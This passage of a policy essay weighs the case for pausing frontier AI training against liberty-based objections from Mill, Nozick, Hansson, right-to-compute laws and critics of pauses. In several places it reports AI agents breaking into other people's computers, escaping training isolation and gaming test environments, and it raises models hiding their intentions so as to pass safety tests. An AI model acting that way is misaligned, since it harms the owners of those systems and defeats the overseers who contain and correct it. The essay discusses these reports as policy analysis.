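The best reason to think a pause could outlast Gan's limit is that governments could control new chips. In Gan's model, the follower adds compute throughout the pause and can use it in secret. Under Plan A, a secret programme would have only the chips that inspectors had missed. Gan's follower starts with about as much research power as 1.7% of the leader's compute would provide, which is close to the 1.5% of chips that inspectors are expected to miss under Plan A. The main difference is that the follower's compute then grows. If it stopped growing, Gan's equation would give a constant catch-up time of about 15 months, and the pause would justify its monitoring indefinitely if his other assumptions held.

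The best reason to think a pause would fail sooner is that training methods keep improving. Gan's clock counts only hardware, which increases a secret programme's compute fourfold a year. If methods also become three times as efficient each year, as the estimate in the previous section suggests, the programme's effective compute would grow twelvefold a year. It would double every three to four months, and after about a year the pause would no longer be worth the monitoring it requires. Better methods also make every hidden chip more useful, so controlling new chips wouldn't completely stop effective compute from growing.

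For now, the second reason is stronger. Methods are already improving, while no government has a register of the world's AI chips. The plan aims to slow this progress, but it would also make most research public. In a discussion of the plan posted by the AI Futures Project, one critic wanted penalties for researchers who pass on new ideas about AI, much as governments restrict what experts can publish about radar and nuclear weapons. The reply was that such limits would make it harder for the public to judge the risks of AI, and that restricting speech is generally bad.

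## Does a pause violate the liberty of those whose work it stops?

A law that limits training runs would stop people who may never have harmed anyone. The best-known rule for when a government may restrict people is the harm principle, which the English philosopher John Stuart Mill set out in *On Liberty* (1859). Under this principle, society may use power over people against their will only to prevent harm to others, not for their own good or because it disapproves of how they live.

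Preventing harm isn't always enough to justify interference either. Mill wrote that "damage, or probability of damage" to others can justify it, but that society should still leave many harmful actions alone. For example, someone who wins a job disappoints the other candidates, but they have no right to be protected from that. Mill would have given no more weight than Pigou did to a software firm's loss of customers to a better AI model.

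### Is training anyone else's business?

Training isn't private when agents get onto the internet while they are still being trained, as they did in some of OpenAI's runs in 2026. A developer could argue that training is private because the company is only doing arithmetic on its own chips, and that might be true of a model that stays sealed in a laboratory.

Most frontier training is also preparation for selling something, and Mill considered trade a social act. He supported free trade because it produces cheaper and better goods, not because limits on producers violate the principle of liberty. He thought governments could in principle make employers protect workers in dangerous jobs. On this view, a company can fairly complain that a compute cap is costly or useless, but that complaint is about the cap's results, not the company's liberty.

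Mill was more protective of buyers than of sellers, and he objected on buyers' behalf to laws meant to keep a product from them, such as a ban on alcohol. A pause also keeps future models from people who want them, so a patient waiting for a treatment those models could help develop may have a stronger complaint than the developer does. But Mill was objecting to laws that stop buyers from doing as they like with their own lives, whereas a pause is meant to protect other people.

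Mill accepted that governments can act before any harm occurs. He also thought they were especially likely to abuse this power, because almost any freedom makes some crime easier. His example was poison, which has legitimate uses but can also be used for murder. He would have made sellers record each buyer's name and address, the quantity and the stated purpose. The chip registers in several proposals for a pause are nearly the same measure. He opposed requiring a doctor's certificate for every sale, since this would make poison expensive and sometimes impossible to get for honest purposes. Licensing every training run would have the same fault, but licensing only the few largest would inconvenience far fewer people.

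Another of his examples concerns stopping someone on uncertain evidence, but the person in it risks only his own life. If an official sees a man about to cross a bridge known to be unsafe, and there is no time to warn him, the official may pull him back. If the bridge is only possibly dangerous, the official should warn the man and let him decide, because only he can judge whether crossing is worth the risk. A developer that starts a dangerous training run also risks everyone else's life, without their consent, so the example doesn't show that the developer should be left to decide.

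Mill would also have allowed the law to make getting drunk an offence only for a person who had already been violent when drunk. By analogy, a regulator has better grounds for restricting a company whose agents have broken into other people's computers than one with a clean record. This favours restrictions on particular developers over a pause for all of them, although by the autumn of 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic had agents that had broken into other people's computers.

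### How much risk may people impose on others?

Nearly everything people do puts somebody at risk. In the United States, roughly 1.2 people die for every 100 million miles driven, so a ten-mile drive has about a one in eight million chance of ending in a death. If any risk at all justified interference, nobody could drive or cook in a block of flats. But requiring certainty of harm would be too strict, because the police could not stop drunk drivers before they hit someone.

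In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), a defence of libertarianism, the American philosopher Robert Nozick started from the view that people have rights that nobody may violate, and asked how small a chance of violating them still counts as a violation. He doubted that a theory of natural rights could give a precise limit. One alternative is to allow risky actions as long as those who take them compensate anyone they injure. Nozick thought this would fail for some actions, because people would live in fear of them even if they expected compensation, and because nobody can compensate the dead.

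Nozick argued that society may prohibit risky actions but may have to compensate the people it stops. His example was a ban on driving by people with epilepsy. Most of them would never have hit anyone, and without a car they may struggle to live a normal life. Those who gain safety from the ban should therefore compensate them, for instance by helping to pay for taxis. Nobody has to compensate a man for stopping him from playing Russian roulette on strangers, because he loses nothing that people ordinarily need. Nozick used the same reasoning to defend the state. According to the Fraser Institute's *The Essential Robert Nozick* (2023), he thought private enforcement of justice put other people at enormous risk, so a dominant protection agency could forbid it but owed compensation.

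On this principle, the public would owe a large AI developer little. Training frontier models isn't something people generally do, and a company that has to wait six months can still sell its existing products. A small laboratory that could no longer use its only cluster would have a better claim to compensation. If it had 20,000 chips that rent for $2 an hour (an invented price), a six-month pause would cost it about $175 million, or less if it found other work for the chips. A duty to pay would also discourage governments from imposing a pause for a risk they didn't believe in.

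However, compensation could encourage false threats. Nozick considered a neighbour who plans an ugly building only so that people will pay him not to build it, and thought such a payment was no better than blackmail. Before paying a developer to cancel a training run, a government would need some evidence that the developer had intended to carry it out.

Other libertarians may reject the whole approach. Warren (2026) argues in *The Background, Failure, and Aftermath of Nozick’s Attempt to Justify the State* that Nozick's defence of the state fails at every step. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick’s Political Philosophy*, Nozick later wrote that a society may force its members only to respect one another's negative rights (rights against interference). A pause could still meet that condition if people have a right not to have others gamble with their lives.

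In a 2003 article, *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance*, the Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson proposed that everyone has a right not to have others expose them to risk, but that good enough reasons can override it. In his view, exposing a person to a risk is acceptable only if it is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. Driving roughly meets this condition, because a pedestrian benefits from goods that arrive by road, probably travels by car at other times, and can claim on a driver's insurance.

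Frontier training does worse on Hansson's test. A person exposed to the risk may eventually get better medicine from the training, but a handful of companies decide how much risk she bears, and no insurer could pay for a catastrophe. The number of people exposed matters too. A run with a one in a million chance of killing everyone would add only about as much risk to each life as 80 miles of driving, but its expected death toll would be 8,000. A government could make training acceptable by creating a fairer system, with publicly approved safety standards and some way to share the benefits. Hansson's test therefore supports licences better than a long halt. If applied strictly, it would also rule out a lot of existing industry, including many coal-fired power stations.

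Suppose experts put the chance of catastrophe from a training run somewhere between 0.01% and 2% and can't narrow it down. Under Mill's principle, society may consider stopping the run, but should do so only if that would do more good than harm. Under Nozick's, society may stop the run if it compensates anyone it seriously disadvantages. Both principles require the government to justify the restriction, whereas Hansson's requires the developer to justify exposing people to the risk, so uncertainty counts against the developer. Much of the disagreement about a pause is over who has to make the case when nobody has good evidence.

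### Which freedoms would a pause restrict?

People who object that a pause violates freedom may have several freedoms in mind. A temporary cap on the largest training runs would restrict some of these freedoms much less than the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft agreement, which combines a low cap with limits on research.

| Freedom | Temporary cap on the largest runs | Low cap with research limits |
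|---|---|---|
| To think and publish | Not affected | Some papers and code become illegal |
| To experiment | Any method, on a smaller scale | Only approved methods above a low limit |
| To use one's own equipment | Any use except a run above the cap | Even fairly small clusters move to monitored sites |
| To earn a living | Most jobs continue, some on other projects | Some specialists have to change field |

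Mill gave the freedom to think and publish the most protection, but he allowed one exception. People may write in a newspaper that corn dealers starve the poor, but the police may stop them from saying it to an angry mob outside a corn dealer's house. A paper on a better training method is closer to the newspaper article, since readers need chips, money and time before they can do anything dangerous with it. It would be closer to the speech if anyone could run the method at home the same day.

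Experiments have weaker protection because they can hurt people directly. A chemist's right to study explosives doesn't include a right to set them off in a city. But limits on experiments also restrict thought to some extent, since researchers often have to test an idea to find out whether it's true. Under a high cap, they could still test most ideas on a smaller scale, but not ideas about what happens only in very large models.

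American law gives little protection to the freedom to earn a living in a particular way. Since the 1950s, the Supreme Court has upheld ordinary business regulations if the legislature could have had a rational reason for them. Property owners have somewhat more protection, because the government must pay for what it takes. In 2002 the Court considered a moratorium that had stopped landowners from building near Lake Tahoe for 32 months while planners studied how to protect the lake. It ruled that a temporary halt doesn't automatically require compensation, but said that one lasting more than a year might deserve special scepticism. The case was about land, and a court might treat chips differently, but the ruling suggests that a short AI pause could be lawful without the payments Nozick might have required.

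### Freedom of research and code as speech

The United Nations' International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights commits governments to respect "the freedom indispensable for scientific research". They may limit this freedom only by law, and only to promote the general welfare in a democratic society. China has ratified the covenant. The United States signed it in 1977 but never ratified it, so the treaty doesn't bind the country where most of the leading developers work.

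In 2020 the committee that oversees the covenant published its interpretation of the right to science. The committee said the right includes researchers' freedom to choose their aims and methods and to withdraw from projects they consider unethical. It supported precautions against serious and irreversible harm even without full scientific certainty, but warned that they shouldn't block beneficial progress. A pause could meet these conditions if a legislature passed it and kept it proportionate to the danger. Informal pressure from officials on a few companies would not be a limit set by law.

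Article 13 of the European Union's Charter of Fundamental Rights states that scientific research "shall be free of constraint", and other articles protect property and the freedom to conduct a business. But the Charter allows limits on all these freedoms if they are set out in law, leave the essence of the right intact, and are necessary and proportionate. A cap on a few very large training runs would probably leave the essence of free research intact, though a ban on studying network designs might not.

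Proportionality would be the harder condition for any pause to meet. A court would ask whether better isolation and monitoring could make training safe enough without stopping it. OpenAI's own tests suggest that safeguards can help a lot, which would weaken the case for a pause, but its strengthened isolation failed within five weeks in 2026.

In the United States, a researcher challenging a pause would probably rely on the constitutional protection of speech. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption method as a paper and as source code. The government classed encryption software as a weapon and told him he needed an export licence. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), two of the three judges on a federal appeals panel held that his source code was speech. They struck down the licensing rules because officials had almost unlimited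 discretion and courts couldn't review their decisions quickly.

The ruling is weaker than its reputation. The court withdrew it a few months later so a larger group of judges could rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing. Other appeals courts agreed in 2000 and 2001 that code can be speech. But the 2001 court upheld a ban on posting a program for copying DVDs, because the ban targeted what the program did rather than any idea it expressed.

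A compute cap is on the permissible side of that distinction because it would apply only when somebody ran a training program on enough chips. A developer could publish its entire program without breaking the cap. A law that made researchers get permission before publishing a training method would be much closer to the rules in Bernstein's case. It would need narrow criteria, fast decisions and access to a judge, and a court might still strike it down.

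### Right-to-compute laws

In April 2025 Montana became the first state to pass a law protecting the private use of computers in general. The Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) covers hardware, software, algorithms and networks. If a restriction on owning or using these for lawful purposes infringes the rights to property and free expression, the Montana Code Annotated's *Right to compute* (2025) requires it to be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest".

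The Act defines a compelling interest as a government interest of the highest order in protecting the public that the government can't achieve by less restrictive means. Its examples include preventing fraud, protecting people from harmful deepfakes and dealing with nuisances from data centres. Catastrophic risk isn't on the list, though the list isn't meant to be complete.

A pause in Montana would therefore have to survive a difficult test on uncertain evidence. The state could never succeed if it had to show that a catastrophe would otherwise happen. If it only had to show a serious danger that no milder measure would reduce enough, a short pause on the largest runs might pass. A general halt to AI research would fail under either standard because it isn't narrowly tailored.

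The Act binds only state and local government and expressly doesn't override federal law, so Congress could impose a national pause that applied in Montana. A later Montana legislature could also change the Act, unless the state's courts agreed that the right was already part of the state constitution.

Supporters sometimes describe the law as more demanding of developers than it is. The Mackinac Center's *Right to compute moves forward in other states* (2026) says it requires a shutdown mechanism that returns control to people. The enacted text doesn't include that requirement. It requires only that operators of critical infrastructure controlled by AI have a risk management policy, and only after they have started using the system.

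Other states have considered similar laws. Many of the bills draw on ALEC's *Right to Compute Act*, a template from the American Legislative Exchange Council, a conservative group that drafts bills for state legislators. The template shares some of its wording with Montana's law. In New Hampshire, the trade association NetChoice supported a bill that it said would subject restrictions to strict scrutiny, the hardest test in American constitutional law (NetChoice's *New Hampshire HB 1124, The Right to Compute Act* (2026)). The bill went to further study and didn't become law (Citizens Count's *HB 1124 (2026)* (2026)). Ohio and South Carolina were also considering bills in early 2026.

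These bills are part of a wider effort to stop lower levels of government from regulating AI. Route Fifty's *More states look to preempt local AI laws, report finds* (2026) describes 12 bills in nine states that would limit local rules, some by creating a right to compute. Gizmodo's *Right-to-Compute Laws Are Spreading Across the US, as Electricity Bills Skyrocket* notes that these laws are appearing as large companies race to build data centres. That timing is a reason to ask who gains from the laws, though the same law can protect both a student's laptop and a corporation's data centre.

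### Should innovation need permission?

Barkley and Chinault, of the Abundance Institute, support right-to-compute laws because they think nobody should need a "permission slip" from the government to develop or use AI. Before these laws existed, Adam Thierer, a technology policy researcher, made the general argument in his 2014 book *Permissionless Innovation*. He wrote that people should be free to experiment with new technologies by default, and that society can deal with most problems after they appear.

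Thierer applied this to AI with Brent Orrell and Chris Meserole in the R Street Institute's *Stop the AI Pause*, a reply to the open letter of March 2023. They argued that courts, consumer protection laws and agencies that can recall defective products could already handle many of AI's risks, and that governments could develop new rules as "actual, rather than anticipated, problems arise". They had heard doctors at the Cleveland Clinic describe using AI to detect strokes and cancers early, and warned that a pause could delay such advances.

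This argument is strongest against a rule that requires everyone to get permission first. Most AI projects put nobody at serious risk, and officials would struggle to predict which ones would prove valuable. But Thierer's default has always had an exception where there is a compelling argument that an invention will cause serious harm. So he and the supporters of a pause disagree mainly about whether frontier training falls under that exception. Restricting only training above a high threshold would avoid most of the objection, because everyone below it could continue without permission.

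The 2023 essay also needs updating. Some problems that were only anticipated then have since happened, such as agents breaking into other companies' systems. Orrell, Thierer and Meserole would presumably point out that the damage so far has been small enough for ordinary law to handle. Their approach fails only for harms that nobody can remedy afterwards, such as the theft of a dangerous model's weights, which an agency can't recall the way it recalls a faulty car.

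### Could a temporary pause become permanent?

Matthew Barnett made this objection in the online debate of September 2023. He thought there was a 10% to 50% chance that society would eventually hold back advanced AI for more than ten years, with no fixed end date. This could happen through an outright ban or through rules too strict for anyone to satisfy. It could also begin with a short pause that governments kept extending. After the Fukushima accident in March 2011, Germany shut its oldest nuclear reactors for a planned three months. They never reopened, and Germany closed its last reactors in 2023.

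Germany had passed a law in 2002 to phase out nuclear power, so the accident probably sped up a policy that was already popular. But Barnett also had a reason to expect this with AI in particular. If developers must prove that a model is safe before a pause can end, they may never manage it, because a model that hides its intentions could pass every test. The compute overhang would also grow during the pause, so governments might become more afraid to end it.

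An expiry date is the obvious remedy. If a pause ends unless the legislature votes to renew it, supporters have to make their case again, and developers don't have to prove the absence of danger. But an expiry date doesn't guarantee that a measure will end. In 2001 the US Congress gave several of the Patriot Act's surveillance powers an end date, and in 2006 it made most of them permanent. The 2025 US suspension of dangerous virus research also outlasted the deadline for its replacement. A stronger expiry rule would limit the number of renewals, or require fresh evidence and a larger majority each time.

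Barnett raises a serious objection to open-ended pauses and to any that require proof of safety. He said in 2023 that he was unsure about brief pauses, and his argument doesn't refute the case for one with a firm expiry date. The AI pauses since then have shown little sign of becoming permanent. The companies that imposed them were eager to restart, and OpenAI's best-known pause lasted at most 11 days. But those pauses were voluntary, and a legal pause would also have supporters who want it to continue for other reasons, such as protecting jobs.

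### Would enforcement lead to tyranny?

In the same debate, Nora Belrose argued that governments probably couldn't establish a worldwide pause, and that it would be worse if they could. She thought the institutions needed to enforce one would raise the risk of a permanent global tyranny, which she counted as an existential risk. She also feared that countries in the pause might go to war with countries outside it. Earlier that year, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky had written that governments should be willing to bomb a data centre that broke a moratorium.

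Barnett explained why a long pause might need such institutions. He estimated that about 10²⁴ FLOP, which cost roughly $1 million at the time, might eventually be enough to train human-level AI, and he expected the price to keep falling. To stop training methods from improving, a world authority would have to police research that most countries treat as free speech.

Zach Stein-Perlman replied in 2023 that he thought people and governments would abandon a pause before they accepted a police state. If he is right, a very long pause is less dangerous than Belrose feared, but also less likely to work. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute has since conceded part of her point by including limits on research in its plan for a pause that could last decades.

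A short pause with a high cap needs much less monitoring. Inspectors would visit large data centres, which are hard to hide and belong mostly to companies and governments. They wouldn't need to read anyone's messages or know what anyone was studying. The inspections would intrude on the owners, but many factories and banks already accept similar ones. The objection therefore counts heavily against a pause meant to last for decades, but only slightly against one meant to last a year.

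The AI race could also threaten liberty. A company or government that reached superintelligence far ahead of everyone else could use it to watch and control people more thoroughly than any pause inspector. Belrose also worried about concentrated power, because she expected a pause to be followed by a sudden jump that could leave a few systems with immense power. People who want to avoid tyranny therefore have reason to examine both the pause and the race it is supposed to interrupt.

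### Would the rules protect the largest companies?

In 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of trying to frighten the public into accepting rules that would protect the company from competitors. Economists call this regulatory capture. The economist Alex Tabarrok has replied that real capture usually happens slowly and out of sight, whereas people are arguing about AI rules in public and are mostly wary of the industry (UA.News).

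An episode in October 2026 weakens that reply. According to UA.News, a draft bill that Anthropic had been promoting in Congress leaked online, and one of the company's senior lobbyists then promised revisions on whether federal rules would override state laws. The leak shows that some of the drafting took place out of public view, though it doesn't show that Anthropic wanted to harm competitors.

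Whether a restriction helps large companies depends on its design. A licence that costs $20 million to obtain would take 0.04% of annual revenue from a company that earns $50 billion and 20% from one that earns $100 million. A pause that covered everyone could also ruin a start-up with six months' cash while its larger rivals relied on income from existing products. A cap on only the largest training runs would instead hold back the leaders while smaller companies catch up. A high threshold would therefore address most of Sacks's objection to a pause, though companies might still try to influence the threshold and its exceptions.

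Sacks's charge concerns motives, but a self-interested company can still be right about a danger. The best protection against self-interest is for a legislature to set the terms of a pause in public and for people with no stake in the leading companies to check the evidence.

### Objections that would defeat any pause

Some people think the government may never restrict an activity because of a harm that might not happen. That would rule out every pause, but also speed limits and most building codes. A more moderate version allows precautions only against measured risks. It is harder to dismiss, and it would still rule out a pause on AI training, because nobody has measured the risk from the next training run. But it would also give people the least protection from the newest dangers, since there is little data on them.

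The other objection that would defeat the case for any pause is that frontier training isn't very dangerous. In 2023 Barnett wrote that the arguments for expecting catastrophe were abstract and had little support from how real AI systems behaved. Belrose argued that training can adjust every part of a model, so it would tend to remove secret plans that did nothing to improve the model's scores. If they were right, a pause would restrict people's freedom without good reason, and limiting it with a threshold or an expiry date would not justify it.

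Evidence since then has weakened their case, though not decisively. In 2026 OpenAI reported that training had reinforced its agents' attempts to get round the limits of a test environment. Belrose's argument covered behaviour that doesn't help a model score well, but some bad behaviour evidently does help. This is still far from showing that a model could or would kill everyone.

The liberty of people outside the industry also matters. Someone who dies in an AI catastrophe loses every freedom, and a developer that goes ahead has decided for her that the risk is worth taking. She can't opt out of that risk the way she could decline to use a product. But a pause also takes a decision away from people, including patients who would gladly accept the risk for an earlier cure. No policy can give both groups what they want, which is a reason for elected governments rather than companies to choose.

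Most of the people exposed to the risk from an American training run live in other countries and can't vote for Congress, so elections don't give everyone a say either. A treaty would at least let their governments help decide how much risk to allow, although many of those governments are not democratic.
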